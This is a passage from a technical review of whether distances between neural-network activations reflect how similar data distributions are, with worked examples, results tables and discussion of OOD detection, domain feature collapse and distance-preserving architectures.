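The last three rows are baselines. Word2vec is an older method that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, and LDA (latent Dirichlet allocation) finds topics from the words that occur together. LDA was at a disadvantage because it was trained only on these sentences, while the language models had already been trained on enormous amounts of text. The random baseline is below 20%, but purity as defined earlier can't be that low. With five equally large domains, the most common domain in a cluster makes up at least a fifth of it. Aharoni and Goldberg must have scored that row differently, so 20%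 is the safer minimum for comparison.

Some of the improvement from left to right is automatic, because when a cluster is split in two, each half gets its own majority label, so purity can't fall. GPT-2 could still lose two points between 10 and 15 clusters because each mixture was fitted afresh. BERT-base's flat row is therefore the most impressive, since five clusters already captured nearly all the domain structure that 15 did. Without PCA, extra clusters barely helped GPT-2, which reached only 41% with 15. PCA only discards dimensions, so the domain information was already in GPT-2's activations, but it did not show up clearly in the raw distances.

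With five clusters, BERT-base put 1,413 of the 2,000 medical sentences in the medical cluster, 340 in the software cluster and only 165 in the legal one, even though the medical texts come from a regulator. More than half of the 597 sentences wrongly placed in the software cluster contained numbers, which occur in every domain and so do little to distinguish them. Of the 372 sentences wrongly placed in the subtitles cluster, 61% contained a personal pronoun or a question mark, compared with 40% of all sentences. So the distances reflected surface form as well as subject. This doesn't count against the view that similar data produce similar activations, because surface form is part of a data distribution, but it means that "similar" data here are not necessarily data about the same subject.

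A network trained for a different task gave a similar result. Del, Korotkova and Fishel (2021), in *Translation Transformers Rediscover Inherent Data Domains*, trained translation models on parliamentary speeches, medical documents, film subtitles and legal texts, without telling the models which text came from where. They then ran k-means with four clusters on averaged activations, for English–Estonian and German–English models. The ranges below cover both language pairs and the training, development and test data:

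| Activations from | Purity, single sentences | Purity, whole documents |
|---|---|---|
| Translation model | 66–73% | 98–100% |
| XLM-R | 44–53% | 70–98% |

The translation models had trained on these same four collections, so some of their advantage over XLM-R, a general multilingual language model, may come from that training data rather than from the task of translating.

The difference between sentence and document results is larger than the difference between the models. Del and colleagues represented a document by the average of its sentence activations and gave all its sentences the document's cluster label. Suppose, in one dimension, that two domains have centres 2 apart and that single sentences scatter around them with a standard deviation of 1.5. Splitting at the midpoint then classifies about 75% of sentences correctly. If a document has 16 independent sentences, the standard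 deviation of its average is 0.375, and the same split classifies 99.6% of documents correctly. Real sentences in a document aren't independent, so the gain in practice is smaller. Del and colleagues suggested that averaging also cancels out shallow features such as sentence length. When they clustered single sentences, one cluster collected sentences about four tokens long from all over the data.

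Both experiments used only a few sources. In *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining*, Sam, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2025) clustered texts from the Pile, a very large training collection that combines sources such as Wikipedia, computer code and medical papers. They used several kinds of vectors, including BERT's and those of a small language model trained on the Pile. With most of them, the majority of texts in a cluster came from a single source, and the small model's vectors gave the purest clusters.

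Small clusters inflate that purity. Sam and colleagues averaged it over 50 million clusters, which contain fewer than 20 texts each on average, judging by the sizes they give, and clusters that small can have high purity partly by chance. If five sources are equally common, two texts drawn at random have an expected purity of 0.6, because they share a source a fifth of the time, for a purity of 1, and otherwise have a purity of 0.5. The result still matters for this view because it extends to the mixed data that developers use.

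In the same study, Sam and colleagues also tested whether the distances help select training data. They kept only the most central text of each cluster, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on the selection, and compared it with a model trained on a random selection of the same size. The model trained on the random selection averaged 51.9 on 23 language tasks. Models trained on selections made with the five kinds of vectors averaged between 52.9 and 53.8, so all five helped slightly. One of the five was just the average of the vectors that a small model assigns to individual tokens before any further processing. It ignores word order and still reached 53.1, so much of the useful similarity may come from shared vocabulary. Word2vec's 73% in the earlier table also suggests this.

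Training on several domains seems to affect whether a model's activations separate them. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen, in *Understanding Domain Learning in Language Models Through Subpopulation Analysis*, trained BERT models from scratch on Amazon reviews, one on five product categories together and others on a single category each. When plotted, the activations for words typical of book reviews were separate from those for general words in the five-category model, but mixed with them in the model trained only on book reviews. A plot is weak evidence by itself, but the pattern makes sense because encoding that a word comes from a book review is of no use to a model trained only on book reviews.

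### Cats, roads and tweets

The experiments so far test whether domains separate. If activation distance tracks similarity, it should also be smaller between closely related domains than between distantly related ones. Ponde and colleagues tested this for images and text.

For images they used ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, both trained on ImageNet. They averaged the activations of 100 reference images of a concept and divided the result by its sum, which gave a typical pattern of activity across neurons that they called a blueprint, $Q_c$. They rescaled each test image's activation in the same way to get $P_x$ and computed

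$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_x\,\|\,Q_c)=\sum_k P_x(k)\,\ln\frac{P_x(k)}{Q_c(k)},$$

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. Take a layer with three neurons and an image whose activation is (6, 3, 1), or (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) after rescaling. Its divergence from a blueprint of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is about 0.04, and from a blueprint of (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) about 0.90. Although this is a KL divergence, it compares the activity patterns of a single image and an average, not two distributions of data. The data processing inequality therefore doesn't apply to it.

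In both networks, images of cats, dogs and cars each diverged least from their own class's blueprint. The blueprints for cats and dogs were the most similar, and those for cats and cars were the least similar. Cats and dogs were also closer to each other than either was to cars by Euclidean, cosine and Mahalanobis distance. Most people would give the same order. However, the study's list of datasets includes one collection for both cats and dogs and a separate one for cars, so differences in photography and image processing may have contributed to this result.

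Ponde and colleagues then looked for differences within a concept. They made a blueprint from photographs of Indian roads and compared it with photographs of other Indian roads and of Turkish roads. The Turkish images had consistently higher divergence in both networks, so the activations reflected a domain shift even though every image showed a road. But a blueprint made from sleeping cats fitted standing cats about as well as it fitted other sleeping cats.

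They suggest that ImageNet training does not reward a network for separating poses, while roads in the two countries differ in vegetation, vehicles and markings, all of which may affect features that the network learned for other purposes. This explanation already relies partly on the second view, that training determines what information activations keep. The two sets of roads also came from different datasets, while both sets of cats came from the same one, so the networks may have responded to differences between cameras as much as differences between countries. Comparing Indian and Turkish roads photographed with the same equipment would help to separate these effects.

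Two concepts that are not ImageNet classes fit the view less well. These were microscopy images and rangoli, a South Asian art form of geometric and floral floor patterns. People can easily recognise each as one kind of picture, but activations varied much more within each than within cats, dogs or cars. The networks' predictions were also scattered, with the five most common labels covering 37% to 63% of the images, compared with 89% to 99% for the familiar classes. So images from one recognisable source need not have similar activations if the networks were not trained to group them.

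For text, Ponde and colleagues chose three pairs that people would find progressively harder to tell apart, with 100 sentences in each group, and averaged the final-layer token vectors of GPT-OSS-20B and BERT-large. The first two columns of numbers give the separation ratio described earlier, where 1 means no separation, computed with cosine distance. The last two give the difference between the groups' covariance matrices, relative to their average size, where 0 means that both groups have the same shape and spread:

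| Pair | Ratio, GPT-OSS | Ratio, BERT | Covariance, GPT-OSS | Covariance, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 | 1.238 | 1.267 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 | 1.268 | 1.195 |
| Hateful and non-hateful tweets | 1.012 | 1.012 | 0.416 | 0.492 |

The tweets easily fit the expected order, since they barely separate by distance in either model. To find out whether the remaining difference in covariance could be chance, Ponde and colleagues shuffled the labels 1,000 times and recomputed the difference. For GPT-OSS, 2.5% of the shuffles gave a difference at least as large, and for BERT 13%, so the evidence for a real difference is weak. Adding an instruction before each tweet to classify it as hateful or not slightly reduced the difference in both models, perhaps because 200 copies of the same instruction made all the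 activations more alike.

The other two pairs don't fit so well. Two branches of computing should be closer to each other than computing is to Shakespeare, but BERT separates the two branches slightly more, with a ratio of 1.505 against 1.487. The covariance measure also reverses the order in GPT-OSS, so the expected order holds in only two of the four columns. With only 100 sentences per group, these differences may be noise. The covariance estimates are especially unreliable because each matrix has 1,275 distinct entries to estimate from those sentences, even after the activations were cut to 50 dimensions.

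The reversal may also come from the ratio itself, which rises when the groups cluster more tightly. Suppose computing and Shakespeare are 0.70 apart on average, with an average distance of 0.47 within those groups, while the two branches of computing are 0.60 apart, with an average of 0.40 within each. The branches are closer together, but their ratio is 1.50, compared with 1.49 for computing and Shakespeare. A difference in tightness is plausible because the Shakespeare lines range from Hamlet's doubts about existence to a joke about brevity, while the information security sentences mostly define related terms.

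### From separate clusters to a measure of difference

The evidence that activations from different domains separate is strong. They do so in several language models, in translation models and in image classifiers, and Uppaal and colleagues' nearly error-free detection of domain changes depends on it. But the first view, in its strongest form, is that distance tracks *how* similar two distributions are. Purity can't establish that, because it measures only the share of sentences that belong to the majority domain in their cluster. If the Koran cluster were ten times as far from the others, every sentence would keep its label and purity would not change.

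How well domains separate also depends on which domains are chosen. Aharoni and Goldberg picked five very different sources, including the Koran and software manuals, with nothing in between. Sources that were more alike separated less well. Del and colleagues found that single sentences from parliamentary speeches and legal texts repeatedly ended up in the same clusters, and that the tweets hardly separated at all. We would expect these failures if the distance between activations shrinks as domains become more alike, so they support a rough ordering, though they don't provide a scale.

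In one narrow case, the distance between mean activations is proportional to the share of the data that has changed. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of a batch of documents consists of typical recipes and the rest of typical news. For any network, the distance from the batch's mean activation to the news mean is then exactly $\alpha$ times the distance between the recipe and news means. But an engineer who doesn't know what was mixed in can't infer the share from the distance. If the recipe mean lies 10 units from the news mean and the legal opinion mean lies 2 units from it, a batch with 10% recipes and a batch with 50% legal opinions both move the mean by 1 unit.

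A distance can also measure one kind of similarity well and another poorly. Sam and colleagues tested whether texts in the same cluster were about equally hard for a language model to predict, by comparing the spread of the model's training loss within clusters to the spread over the whole collection. Gecko, an embedding model built for search, had the third-purest clusters by source but did poorly on this test. So vectors that group texts well by source may still be a poor guide to how a model will behave on them.

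Aharoni and Goldberg ran the nearest thing to a calibration test. They trained a separate German–English translation system on each of their five domains and tested every system on all five. They then compared the systems' BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, with the cosine similarity between the domains' mean BERT activations. The correlation was 0.81, which is high for a measure computed without any translations. But the comparison includes each system's results on its own domain, where similarity is 1 by definition and quality is usually highest, and this probably raises the correlation. Cosine similarity is also the same in both directions, so it cannot capture how translation quality depends on which of two domains the system was trained on. The system trained on subtitles scored 6.4 on the Koran, while the one trained on the Koran scored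 0.5 on subtitles. The subtitles system had 500,000 sentence pairs to learn from and the Koran system about 18,000, and the distance between activations cannot show that difference.

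## The case that activations keep only what the training task needed

Claim (b) requires that similar activations always come from similar source distributions, so one small counterexample is enough to refute it. Activations from different domains often form separate clusters, but that doesn't establish the claim.

### Two domains with identical activations

Describe each document by its source (print or radio) and its topic (politics or sport), and take a network whose activation records only the topic:

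$$\varphi(\text{source}, \text{topic}) = \text{topic}.$$

Suppose that 60% of printed articles and 60% of radio transcripts are about politics, the rest are about sport, and the activations keep only the topic. No document belongs to both sources, so the total variation between the sources is 1. The two distributions of activations are identical, so the total variation between the activations is 0. The data processing inequality allows this decrease. Any score computed from these activations has an AUROC of 0.5, even if the detector is trained on labelled radio transcripts. If only 40% of the transcripts were about politics, the total variation between the activations would be 0.2, but it would reflect the mix of topics and not the source.

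Language models may never discard information this completely. According to *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), models that read text from left to right give different prompts different activations. But the differences between activations can be tiny. Suppose the network above also encoded the source, as 0 for print and 0.001 for radio, while the two topics were 1 apart. A classifier could then separate the sources perfectly, but the source would barely affect the Euclidean distance between activations. So distance can fail to reveal a difference in domain either because the activations lack that information or because they encode it in differences that are too small.

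### Dogs among the cats

Li and colleagues' experiment with dogs is close to the first situation. Their network, a ResNet-18, distinguished airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Any feature that separates animals from vehicles helps with that task, but one that separates cats from dogs does not. In a two-dimensional plot, the dogs' activations overlapped almost entirely with the cats', which fits the AUROC of 0.537 given earlier.

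A plot or a distance might not show information that the activations contain, so neither can prove that information is missing. Li and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test on four networks trained on ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier on labelled activations of ID and OOD images to tell the two apart. They called it an oracle because a real detector has no labelled OOD data. If the oracle has an AUROC of 0.9 on new images, they count the remaining 0.1 as irreducible error, meaning error that no detector using those activations could avoid.

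The oracle could not clearly separate the harder OOD collections, such as ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of classes outside ImageNet's usual thousand. Performance improved with network size, but slowly. Even the largest network tested, a version of the image network DINOv2 trained on a huge collection of unlabelled pictures, had an irreducible error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

"Irreducible" is too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier. Suppose ID activations lie at −2 and 2 on a line and OOD activations lie at 0. A linear classifier cannot separate them, but a rule that flags everything near 0 makes no errors. The oracle's error is therefore good evidence that the information is hard to extract, but it doesn't prove that it is absent.

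Li and colleagues also found that detectors performed much worse than the oracle. They ran PCA on ID and OOD activations together and kept whichever of 32, 64, 128 or 256 components gave the highest Mahalanobis AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers among the four networks, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. Much of the error therefore came from directions irrelevant to the difference between ID and OOD images, rather than from missing information.

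This method requires OOD data, and the chosen components did not transfer. In one of the transformers, the 32 components that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made detection worse for photographs of textures and of plants and animals. Two existing scores designed to find the relevant directions from ID data alone gave the transformers little or no improvement over ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

A one-dimensional example from the same paper shows why the best anomaly score depends on the OOD data. Suppose ID and OOD values are both normally distributed with variance 1, but the ID mean is 0 and the OOD mean is 2. The best score is the value itself, which has an AUROC of 0.92. Distance from the ID mean has an AUROC of only 0.86 because it also gives very low values high anomaly scores. If the OOD mean were −2 instead, the best score would be the negative of the value, and an engineer couldn't tell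 from the ID data which case to expect.

One reply is to show the network some out-of-distribution examples during training. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for "anything else" that contained cups and skyscrapers. It put bottles and cans in the third class, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In another test, they trained a network to be uncertain about a large set of outliers. This improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on altered or differently sourced pictures of familiar classes by more than 10%.

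Some apparent failures come from mistakes in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a similar gap between an oracle and ordinary detectors on a different set of tests, but traced one very poor result to "OOD" images that included a class the network had been trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The dogs experiment doesn't have this problem, because the network never trained on dogs.

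### When all the training data come from one domain

Dogs are a class shift for a network trained on cats. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to domain shift. Suppose a network classifies microscope images of colon tissue. Every training image shows stained tissue under a microscope, so recognising this doesn't help the network tell tissue types apart. The paper argues that training will therefore remove this information from the activations, and that the network may then fail to detect that a photograph of a street comes from a different domain.

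Their theorem splits each input $x$ into domain features $x_d$, such as the look of a microscope image, and class features $x_y$, such as the shapes of cells. It makes three main assumptions:

- The domain features and class features are statistically independent, and the class features alone determine the training label $y$.
- All training data come from one domain.
- Training compresses the activation $z$ as far as it can without losing information about the label.

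The last assumption means that among all activations that keep the label information, training finds one that minimises

$$\mathcal L = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y).$$

Here $I(u;v)$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about another, which is zero when the two are independent. The first term penalises all the information that the activation retains about the input, and the second rewards the information it retains about the label. According to the theorem, $I(x_d;z)=0$, so the activation contains no information about the domain features.

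To illustrate the proof, suppose there are four equally common tissue types, so the label carries 2 bits. The second term is the same for every activation that keeps the label information, so only the first term can vary. Because the network computes $z$ deterministically from $x$, the first term equals the entropy of $z$, the number of bits needed to describe it. An activation that records the tissue type and whether the stain is light or dark needs 3 bits, assuming both shades are equally common for every type. One that records only the tissue type needs 2 bits, which is the minimum. At that minimum, $z$ depends only on the label and therefore contains no information about $x_d$.

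Each assumption is questionable. If one hospital sees more tumours and also uses a different stain, the stain helps to predict the label, so the network can predict better by keeping information about it. Collections such as ImageNet cover many domains, and the background of a photograph helps to identify what is in it. Ordinary training also doesn't minimise $\mathcal L$ directly, and Yang and colleagues accept that real networks may not compress fully.

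Another gap between the theorem and its application is that the mutual information in $\mathcal L$ concerns only the training data, all of which are images of tissue. A network that outputs the tissue type for tissue images and a very different activation for anything else has exactly the same loss as a network that ignores the domain, because the loss doesn't depend on other images. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a street photograph will produce an activation similar to those of tissue images. That conclusion also requires some reason to expect training to produce the simpler network, which ignores the domain.

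In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) give such a reason for a linear network. Each input is $x = y\,a + s$, where $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, $a$ is the direction that separates the two classes, and $s$ is variation unrelated to the class. The network computes $z = Ax$, and training penalises large weights. Weights in directions perpendicular to $a$ increase the penalty without providing information about the label, so the best network sets them to zero. If a new domain shifts every input by $\delta$ in one of those directions, the activation doesn't change, since $A\delta = 0$.

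Even this holds only if the variation perpendicular to $a$ is also unrelated to the variation along $a$. Otherwise the network could use one to cancel the other. For example, if cells look larger in bright images, a network that measures cell size benefits from recording brightness too.

### How much information is left

If a network keeps a little domain information, Fano's inequality limits how well any detector can use it. For two equally common domains, a detector with error rate $e$ must satisfy

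$$-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e) \;\ge\; 1 - I,$$

where $I$ is the number of bits that the activation provides about which domain an input came from. With 0.1 bits, every detector makes at least 32% errors, and with 0.5 bits at least 11%. The inequality works in only one direction. Good detection proves that the activations contain domain information, but poor detection doesn't prove that they lack it, since the detector may use the information badly. Yang and colleagues say explicitly that they did not measure mutual information.

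Their experiments in the 2025 paper used 11 collections of images, including colon tissue, satellite pictures, food and playing cards. For each collection they trained networks on about two-thirds of the classes. They then tested detection of the remaining classes, which share the domain, and of images from other domains, such as handwritten digits and chest X-rays. With kNN distance in a ResNet-50, the average FPR95 was 64.4% for new classes and 25.8% for other domains. (These averages leave out the Rock collection, which behaved unusually.)

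Wrongly accepting a quarter of images from obviously different domains is a poor result, but it still means the networks kept a good deal of domain information. If the activations contained none, ID and OOD images would have the same scores and FPR95 would be 95%. The paper's most striking failure, an FPR95 of 53% for the colon-tissue network, also came from a score based on the classifier's confidence. With kNN distance, the same network's FPR95 was 13.2%.

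The best evidence that training removes domain information comes from DINOv2. Before any training on the 11 collections, kNN distance in its activations had an FPR95 of 0.9% for other domains and 79.7% for new classes. After Yang and colleagues trained the same network to classify each collection, its activations were worse at distinguishing domains, with FPR95 rising to 25.4%, and better at distinguishing classes, with FPR95 falling to 61.9%. The architecture and starting weights were the same, so the change must have come from the additional training.

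### The shape of a collapsed network

The 2026 paper describes this loss geometrically. Let $\mu_c$ be the mean activation of class $c$, $p_c$ the share of examples in that class, and $\mu$ the overall mean. The covariance matrix of the activations is then the sum of two parts:

$$\Sigma = \underbrace{\sum_c p_c(\mu_c-\mu)(\mu_c-\mu)^\top}_{\text{between classes}} + \underbrace{\sum_c p_c\,\mathbb E\big[(z-\mu_c)(z-\mu_c)^\top \mid c\big]}_{\text{within classes}}.$$

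The between-class part occupies few dimensions. Two class means lie on a line, three lie in a plane, and $C$ means occupy at most $C-1$ dimensions, however many numbers the activation has. If training removes nearly all variation within classes, the activations lie almost entirely in this subspace.

Yang and colleagues measured this confinement with the effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions the activations really use. If $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal direction, the effective rank is

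$$r = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i\ln\hat\lambda_i\Big).$$

Two directions with half the variance each give an effective rank of 2, while a split of 90% and 10% gives 1.38. The results for ResNet-50, whose activations have 2,048 numbers, were:

| Dataset | Training classes | Effective rank | Variance within classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon (tissue) | 6 | 5.2 | 0.9% |
| Fashion | 7 | 6.2 | 2.8% |
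| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 2.0% |
| Tissue (kidney) | 5 | 5.3 | 7.2% |
| Yoga | 4 | 4.5 | 65.1% |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 7 | 8.1 | 6.5% |
| Garbage | 6 | 79.0 | 77.2% |
| Rock | 5 | 307.9 | 89.5% |

In the first six datasets, the effective rank is close to the number of classes, which Yang and colleagues classify as severe collapse. They treat Garbage and Rock as controls, expecting the network to retain more variation there because images within a class vary a lot.

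The controls support the prediction about geometry, but the amount of training data may explain some of the difference between the datasets. Yoga, Garbage and Rock have by far the most variation within classes, but they are also the smallest datasets, with fewer than 2,400 training images each. The other five have more than 14,000 each.

The link to detection is weaker still, and a low effective rank alone doesn't mean that detection will fail. If collapse were the main cause of failure, detection should be harder with Colon as the reference than with Rock. But it was harder with Rock in the 2025 experiments, which trained ResNet-50 in the same way. The FPR95 of kNN distance for other domains was 61.8% with Rock and 13.2% with Colon. Rock contains odd images, including one of a marble countertop, and a spread-out reference set makes unfamiliar images harder to detect.

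The same paper shows why collapse *can* prevent distance from revealing that an image is OOD. Each activation is the sum of a part inside the class subspace and a part outside it. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two activations is the sum of the squared distances between their corresponding parts. If the outside parts have an average squared length of at most $\tau^2$, they add at most $4\tau^2$ to the average squared distance. With $\tau^2 = 0.01$, that is at most 0.04, even if the outside parts span 2,000 dimensions. An OOD image whose activation is close to those of a familiar class inside the class subspace will then be close to them overall.

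This argument requires the outside part to be small for both OOD and ID images. Yang and colleagues tested each dataset with five choices of held-out classes. The average squared length of the outside part was larger for OOD images in 28 of 30 tests on the six collapsed datasets and all 10 on Garbage and Rock. The networks had therefore weakened the signal without removing it. Mahalanobis distance, which magnifies directions in which ID data vary little, did better than kNN distance on other domains, with an average FPR95 of 25.6% compared with 35.0%.

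In the extreme case, called neural collapse, long training can shrink the activations in each class towards a single point and spread the class means as evenly as possible. Researchers disagree about whether this harms detection. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) attributes networks' failure to detect simple geometric structures to this compression. *BootOOD* (2025) treats neural collapse as a useful starting point for a detector. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) notes that well-separated classes can help detection, even though compression may limit the variety of features.

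Tighter class clusters make out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs easier to detect when they land between clusters, but not when they land on top of one. For example, if two clusters are centred at 0 and 10 and training reduces their standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, an OOD input at 3 goes from 3 standard deviations from the nearest centre to 30. An OOD input at 0 is still at the centre of a cluster, so it remains undetectable by distance.

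*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a penalty pulled a CIFAR-10 classifier's activations towards their class centres. Classification accuracy improved, but the average AUROC for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) data fell slightly, from 0.948 to 0.937. The drop is too small to be conclusive, especially since part of the detector had been trained on pictures of house numbers, one of the three kinds of OOD data in the test.

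### Borrowing domain information from a pretrained network

If training on one domain removes useful information, an engineer can get it from a network with broader training. Yang and colleagues (2025) used an unmodified DINOv2 as a filter. It rejects an image if the distance to its 50th nearest training image exceeds a threshold that accepts 99% of the training images. A second detector then checks the remaining images using the activations of the network trained on the task. With kNN distance at both stages, the filter lowered the average FPR95 for other domains from 25.8% to 2.5%. The FPR95 for new classes stayed almost the same, at 64.3%.

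The filter works badly when the reference set contains outliers. Outliers in Rock raised the threshold to about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for Colon, and FPR95 for other domains was 52.5%. Accepting only 98% of the training images cut FPR95 to 27.9%, but about doubled the number of in-distribution images rejected.

DINOv2 might also succeed only because its training data included similar pictures. Yang and colleagues tested this with two kinds of medical image that they considered outside its training data. With colon tissue as the reference, the pretrained network wrongly accepted only 0.1% of chest X-rays.

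The filter requires running a second network on every input. Teacher-guided training, from the 2026 paper, avoids this by transferring domain information to the task network during training. DINOv2 serves as the teacher. Let $u(x)$ be its activation for an image and $\mu$ its mean activation over the training set. The method removes the directions that separate the classes,

$$u_{\text{dom}}(x) = (I-P_{\text{cls}})\,(u(x)-\mu),$$

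where $P_{\text{cls}}$ projects onto the subspace of DINOv2's class means. What remains mostly describes variation within classes, such as style and recording conditions. The task network learns to classify images as usual, while a small additional module learns to predict $u_{\text{dom}}(x)$ from the network's activations. This succeeds only if the activations retain the relevant information. After training, the engineer discards both the teacher and the additional module.

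The average FPR95 over the eight datasets was:

| Network and score | Other domains | New classes, same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50 with a teacher, Mahalanobis | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| ResNet-50, kNN | 35.0% | 70.3% |
| ResNet-50 with a teacher, kNN | 22.7% | 68.4% |
| DINOv2 without task training, Mahalanobis | 1.1% | 81.2% |

For other domains, the teacher lowered FPR95 by about 12 points with both scores, and by 11 points with a third score that also uses the classifier's outputs. The paper's text gives a slightly larger improvement for kNN than its table does. Classification accuracy improved or barely changed on seven datasets and fell by 4.1 points on Yoga. The effective rank increased in 39 of 40 tests, which fits the claim that the original training had removed useful dimensions.

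The teacher, DINOv2, has the opposite weakness, in that it almost never mistakes another domain for the reference but misses most new classes within the domain. With colon tissue as the reference, it wrongly accepted every image of a new tissue type at the 95% setting. Its activations separate stained tissue from other images better than they separate one tissue type from another. Even with a teacher, the ResNet-50 missed well over half of the new classes.

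The gains depended on the teacher being different from the student. When Yang and colleagues used DINOv2 as the student too, Mahalanobis FPR95 for other domains fell only from 22.3% to 21.5%. They suggest the teacher added little because both networks started from the same weights. Changing the training objective without adding outside information didn't help. A ResNet-50 trained to pull images of the same class together and push different classes apart did worse than the standard one on other domains, with an FPR95 of 32.0% for Mahalanobis distance and 44.4% for kNN.

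### Networks that preserve distances

An older approach tries to prevent the loss through the design of the network. Researchers who studied uncertainty called the problem feature collapse, meaning that a network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same activation. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, sought activations that satisfy

$$K_L\, \lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert \varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\rVert \;\le\; K_U\, \lVert x-x'\rVert$$

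for every pair of inputs. The upper limit is the Lipschitz condition behind claim (a), and the lower limit is the one that claim (b) needs.

They encouraged both limits by combining two techniques. A residual connection makes a step of the network add a correction $g(x)$ to its input instead of replacing the input. Spectral normalisation rescales the network's weights to limit how much $g$ can stretch distances. If $g$ stretches them by at most a factor $c<1$, then the output $h(x)=x+g(x)$ satisfies

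$$(1-c)\lVert x-x'\rVert \le \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \le (1+c)\lVert x-x'\rVert,$$

because the correction can cancel at most a share $c$ of the original difference.

Like the upper limit, the lower limit weakens with every step. With $c=0.5$, 12 steps could still shrink a distance by a factor of 4,096. Image networks also have steps that reduce the number of dimensions, and no continuous function can turn the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image into 512 numbers without giving some different images the same activations. So the techniques make collapse less likely but can't rule it out.

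Mukhoti and colleagues then fitted a separate Gaussian to the activations of each class and treated inputs in low-density regions as unfamiliar. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this method detected pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.979 and CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.913. Using the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier's predictions gave 0.944 and 0.894. On ImageNet-O, a collection of images chosen to fool ImageNet classifiers, the method's AUROC was only 0.594 with ResNet-50. With VGG-16, an older network without residual connections or spectral normalisation, it was 0.517, barely above chance. That comparison fits their explanation, but the two networks differ in many other ways.

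A later paper, *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024), found that spectral normalisation made little difference in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. With an ordinary classifier, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 was 0.884 with or without it, and the AUROC for house numbers fell from 0.945 to 0.941. However, the test used a coefficient of 3 for the stretching limit, and the argument above gives no lower limit once $c$ reaches 1. The result is therefore evidence against the technique as people use it, not against preserving distances.

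*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) built both limits into the network. After training on pictures of clothing, this network was better at detecting handwritten digits and images of letters than an earlier method that only encouraged the limits, and it classified the clothing more accurately. However, these are small, simple greyscale images, and distance between pixels is more meaningful for them than for photographs.

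*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) tested both simple and harder tasks. The constraints reduced feature collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. The constraints also improved detection for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but made no significant difference for CIFAR-100 or for microscope images of tissue. Training the network to reconstruct its input, another proposed remedy, did not prevent collapse. Broader training data helped more. With CIFAR-100 as the reference, initial training on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 raised one method's detection score from 81.7 to 90.2. This agrees with the DINOv2 results, since a network trained to distinguish a thousand varied classes should retain more features.

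Preserving distances also has drawbacks. Charpentier and colleagues trained networks on plain handwritten digits and tested them on coloured ones. Networks that had to retain colour classified the coloured digits less accurately, because colour affected their activations despite being irrelevant to the task. Postels, Segu and colleagues had already found in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) that methods of this kind detect OOD data well but estimate their own reliability poorly as the data gradually shift.

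A detector, too, has to ignore some differences. Li and colleagues describe a reference set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A detector that tracks how common each breed is would therefore rate almost any dog as far stranger than any cat. Activations that ignore breed would work better for an engineer who wants to detect other animals, but they would be useless for detecting a new breed.

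## The case that distance misreads information the activations contain

A network can retain the information that separates two groups of data but arrange their activations so that distance from a reference set doesn't reveal it. The evidence comes from experiments, such as Li and colleagues' oracle test, that compare a distance score with a classifier trained on labels, both using the same measurements. If only the classifier can separate the groups, the measurements contain information that the distance score doesn't use.

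### One set of measurements, two methods

Saghir ran this comparison on language models, mainly the small model Qwen3-0.6B. The measurements describe how a text's activations change from layer to layer, which the paper calls a trajectory. If $h_l^{(t)}$ is the vector of token $t$ at layer $l$, the similarity between neighbouring layers is

$$c_l = \operatorname{mean}_t\, \cos\!\big(h_l^{(t)}, h_{l+1}^{(t)}\big),$$

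averaged over every token except the last. Nine numbers then describe each text:

- Five come from $c_l$: its mean over layers, its minimum, its value about a sixth of the way through the network, the average change $1-c_l$ in the last third of the layers, and the ratio of that change to the average change in the first third.
- Two describe how much the text's token vectors differ from one another. One is the slope of this variation across layers and the other is its standard deviation across layers.
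- Two compare the outputs of a layer's two main components, self-attention and a small network called a multilayer perceptron. One is the average cosine similarity between the outputs. The other is how much attention's share of their combined size changes from the first third of the layers to the last.

The detector standardises these numbers using 200 to 250 ID texts and computes the Mahalanobis distance from their mean. It uses no OOD texts. Saghir tested it on toxic chatbot conversations, hateful tweets, spam text messages and jailbreak prompts, which try to make a model ignore its safety rules. Each test used ordinary texts of the same general kind as the reference.

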